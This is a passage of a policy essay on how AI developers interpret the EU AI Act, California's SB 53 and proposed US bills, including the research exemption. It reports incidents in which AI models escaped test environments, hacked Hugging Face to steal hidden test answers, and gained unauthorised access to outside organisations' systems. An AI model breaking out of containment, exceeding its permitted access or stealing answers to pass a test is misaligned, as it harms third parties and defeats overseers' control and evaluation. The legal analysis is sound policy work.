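The largest change was a delay to the high-risk duties. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and to systems covered by product laws from 2 August 2028. The legislators' main reason was that the standards companies needed were not ready. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

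The delay gives companies time, but it also postpones the evidence that would settle disputes like the one over the logistics firm's software. No authority will fine a provider for misclassifying a recruitment tool before the end of 2027, and no court is likely to rule on such a case until some time after that. Until then, readers of the Act have a draft, private questionnaires and their lawyers' advice.

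It also lets providers comply with only the letter of the Act. Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design is unchanged. A supplier of software that ranks job applicants therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning it, since a significant redesign to make the rankings fairer would trigger all the duties.

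## How AI developers read frontier safety rules

Suppliers of hiring software have until December 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the companies that build the largest AI models got no delay. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider must document its model and adopt a copyright policy. Under Article 55, providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fortune (2026) reports that the risks the European Commission has in mind include cyber offence and loss of control.

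Like Nvidia, these developers gain directly from reading restrictions narrowly and can afford specialist lawyers to help them do it. But Article 55 sets no limit that an engineer could design a model to stay under. The Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations to decide which models carry these duties, although the leading models are far above it. Developers who want leeway therefore have to get it by interpreting words such as "testing" and "release".

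### Signing the code of practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code, written by independent experts, on how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs and follows the code can show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it used another method. This is close to a safe harbour, though the Commission does not promise immunity.

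The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

When Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). If Kaplan was right, companies that signed agreed to do more than the Act requires. The Commission offers the code as a source of certainty, but signing also gives the regulator a longer and more detailed list of promises to check. Meta is still bound by Article 55 and has to show by some other means that it complies, without knowing in advance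 what the Commission will accept.

xAI accepted the chapter that deals with the most dangerous models and rejected the other two. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, it called parts of the Act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". A company that wanted as little safety regulation as possible would hardly have chosen that chapter. The refusals are therefore poor evidence that developers read safety duties narrowly. Copyright rules can affect what data a company may train on, which may matter more to its costs than a safety report.

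The companies that signed the code now help to interpret it through a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that is meant to ensure that it is applied consistently. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its existing work on safety, security and transparency matched the code. British financial firms likewise began by concluding that they already treated customers fairly. In OpenAI's case the match may be real, because the code's drafters could draw on safety frameworks that the leading companies had already published.

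Some parts of the code are vague even to readers who want to comply. Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, more than a year after companies had begun signing, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* addressed how to interpret the commitment. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist for allocating four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Like the data protection board's six factors for research, the checklist could easily become a form that every company fills in the same way.

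### The Commission's first enquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's firm, which represents providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September.

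By then the Commission faced difficult cases involving three AI developers. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The Next Web reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the hidden answers to their test. Anthropic disclosed that a model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model guessed login details it believed were within the scope of the exercise.

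OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the first requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

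In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

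### Does the research exemption cover an escaped agent?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. Under that paragraph, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Such work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

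Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That probably helps a university more than OpenAI, which develops models to sell. Recital 25, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. It also places "product-oriented" testing outside the Act until the product is on the market or in service. The drafters therefore meant to leave commercial testing alone, so a company that relies on Article 2(8) is not exploiting a mistake in the wording.

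Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary by the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny, also gives the opposing view of an unnamed Commission official. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as with Hugging Face. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

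The comparison explains why regulators want the power, but the Commission still has to connect it to the binding text. There are at least four ways to try:

| Argument for applying the Act | What supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The escaped model affected the EU market | Hugging Face's operations are global, and the incident reached customers in the EU | Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and an attack supplies nobody |
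| The test had become one "in real world conditions" | The agent attacked live systems | The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended use |
| The company was already using the model itself | "Putting into service" includes supply for the provider's "own use in the Union" | That phrase covers AI systems, and the use may have been outside the EU |
| Article 55 covers risks from development | It requires providers to deal with risks that stem from developing a model as well as from selling it | Article 2(8) limits the scope of the whole Act, Article 55 included |

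The argument from Article 55 looks the strongest, because providers could hardly assess risks from development if every duty began on the day of release. The code goes further. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that it commits companies to assess systemic risk along "the entire model lifecycle", including before a model is on the market, and to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this argument better than the comparison with a virus. However, the code is a way of showing compliance and cannot remove an exemption from the Act.

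The exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so whether it applies may depend largely on each model's sale date. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) frames the question as one of models escaping from testing, and the legal experts it consulted said both incidents happened before release in the EU. The Next Web described one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If a model involved was already available to European customers, the exemption would be much harder to use.

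Developers also use models internally before selling them. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was in internal use for about six months before its release. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and thinks the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that view, the exemption would end once staff began using a model for ordinary work, unless the sole purpose was scientific research. Pistillo accepts that this is less certain for general-purpose models, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market.

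Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house. Recital 97 can be cited for or against that assumption (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). Under the recital, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to them. The next sentence excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

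The four-question test favours the companies on whether the Act covers testing at all. The Act's wording supports them, as does the official interpretation that most people would find, the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. This page of answers for the public places research and development before release outside the Act. Nobody has been fined. An anonymous official's remark to a journalist is a weaker guide than an FAQ, and even an FAQ guarantees little, as American exporters learned. The text is unclear on whether the Act covers what happens after an escape, and both sides have a reasonable case.

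None of this shows how OpenAI and Anthropic themselves read the exemption. The public argument for it comes from outside lawyers, and neither company immediately replied to Bloomberg's questions. Both disclosed the incidents and handed over documents before the AI Office demanded them, but a company confident that the Act did not apply might have done the same to protect its reputation or avoid a dispute with a regulator that can restrict its sales.

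The Commission also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter reported by Uuk, The Future Society and two other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

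### When a company breaks its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. This applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They may change a framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have followed it, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

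New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar design. After amendments, its main duties were due to begin on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

As Pistillo notes, SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models, so a company in California cannot argue that the duty begins at release. The EU Act leaves that question open. SB 53's incident reporting rules are narrower. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and a hack of another company's servers would not meet that description, although it might fit another part of the definition.

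The best-known dispute over a company's own framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated it as its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against it. The group said OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

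OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had intended these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and told Fortune it was confident it complied with SB 53.

OpenAI wrote the ambiguous wording itself, unlike a company interpreting a statute. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the model had the autonomy that its interpretation made decisive. It may have intended that meaning all along and worded it badly, but a company that discovers the ambiguity after a model has reached the threshold would struggle to prove this.

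The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI and cannot enforce the law, so its allegation is not a finding. The four-question test gives little help here, because the wording is disputed and there was no official interpretation or penalty to consult. The stakes are clearer, since the maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with what a leading developer would lose by delaying a major release. This imbalance favours the bold reading, as it did for Nvidia.

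Laws of this kind may also change how companies write their frameworks. A cautious lawyer would avoid promising a named safeguard at a named threshold, which is easy to check, and would instead promise "appropriate measures", a commitment that is almost impossible to break. The company would then over-comply with the law's ban on misleading statements while telling the public less. SB 53 limits this by listing topics that a framework must cover, but the company still decides how precisely to cover them. Researchers could test whether this happens by comparing the number of specific thresholds and safeguards in frameworks published before and after January 2026.

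### Where developers have reason to hold back

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has given AI companies another reason to be careful about what they say. Bot Mutiny lists reports that the FTC confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in late September 2026, and on 14 October sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

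A deception case starts from a company's statement, so a detailed safety report gives the FTC more to compare with the company's conduct than a short one does. Reports on the FTC's demands do not identify any company that has disclosed less because of them. Google disclosed its incident in September, before the FTC confirmed its investigation but after OpenAI and Anthropic had received weeks of bad publicity for theirs. The Commission's scientific panel was worried that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews, but that worry does not depend on the FTC. If companies do start disclosing less, the first signs would probably be shorter system cards (the documents published with new models) and fewer accounts of near misses that no law requires them to report.

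A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents violated California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. A ruling against OpenAI would probably make developers more careful with cybersecurity tests that have any connection to the internet, and most critics would welcome that caution.

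Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service deter independent researchers, who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action if they probe a model for dangerous behaviour. They asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research. Security researchers had much the same concern when they could not tell whether the 2015 export rule covered their work, but here much of the doubt comes from a private contract.

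Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers notify each other and pause related work when a model fails a safety test. They named antitrust law as an obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict what they produce. The antitrust question became more practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause to let safety research catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Alaga and Schuett did not report any authority acting on this legal risk, so it is unclear how much antitrust law, rather than rivalry, keeps companies from coordinating.

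### Predictions for the bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a fourth bill in September, with an AI Safety Board and civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. No developer has had to comply with these duties, so the predictions below are inferences from older rules.

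Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would probably read this requirement narrowly when deciding whether it applies, but cautiously when filling in the application. Each week of delay would cost a company sales, so its lawyers would look closely at whether a limited preview is a "release" and whether an updated model is a new one. The EU argument over "placed on the market" raises similar questions.

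Once a company applies for approval, it has reason to exceed the standard. In Baker and Raskolnikov's model, a cautious regulator approves only applications that clear the standard by a wide margin. The prediction that developers will read the duty to seek approval narrowly would be wrong if they routinely sought approval for previews and minor updates that they could plausibly treat as exempt. Congress could make the narrow reading harder by tying the duty to a measurable event, such as the first use of a model by anyone outside the company, but companies would then have a reason to keep models in-house for longer.

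The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. If the regulator expresses the limit as a number, developers would probably aim just below it, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. They would have more room to do this than Nvidia had, because a chip's speed is fairly easy to measure, whereas a model's test score depends on how much computing power and which tools the tester provides. A developer could stay within the limit by testing a model with little computing power and few tools, then selling it with more of both.

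The effect of a vague limit, such as a ban on "unsafe" growth, would be harder to predict. In Calfee and Craswell's railway example, a little doubt leads to caution but a lot leads to laxity, and nobody knows how much doubt developers would feel. The regulator could make avoidance harder by running the tests itself and not telling the company in advance which ones it will use.

**Liability for what models do to others.** The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This seems the least likely of the three duties to produce either over-compliance or compliance with the letter only. If a company must pay for all the damage its models cause, however careful it was, it has no legal limit to misjudge. In the railway's terms, its profit is simply

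$$P(x) = B(x) - L(x),$$

which is highest at $x^*$, the best level for society.

Developers' conduct would move away from that level because some victims will never find out that a model caused their loss, and a small developer may not have the money to cover a very large loss. In both cases, the developer bears less of the loss from risky activity than others do. Developers would therefore probably accept that the duty applies to them but dispute, after the event, whether a model caused the harm or whether its action was unintended. They might also become cautious about recording near misses, since the records could help a claimant in court. If Congress wants both compensation and openness, it could bar the use of mandatory incident reports as evidence of fault, much as some accident investigation regimes do.

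The fine in the Schatz–Warner bill is unlikely to push a leading company into over-compliance at first. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $91 million, while a company with $30 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $900 million under the EU's Act. The bill's penalty also accrues daily, so it starts small and lacks the sudden jump that makes a cautious reading attractive. It gives a company a strong reason to stop once the regulator has objected, but a weaker reason to avoid borderline conduct beforehand.

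A company's reading of a rule would also depend heavily on who makes the decision. The executive who approves a release shares in its success and is likely to favour the bolder interpretation, while the lawyer who approves a safety report is in much the same position as a data protection officer and is likely to favour the cautious one. A company could then give a narrow reading to a duty to restrict its models and a broad reading to a duty not to mislead the public. Both readings would leave outsiders with less protection than the drafters intended.

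The SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies might counter this, because an evaluator who sees the work every week can reject a convenient interpretation much sooner than a court can, as Britain's financial regulator did with firms' first account of fairness. But, as legal endogeneity would predict, evaluators who spend years in one company may come to regard its procedures as what the law requires, particularly if the regulator has too few experts to write its own standard.
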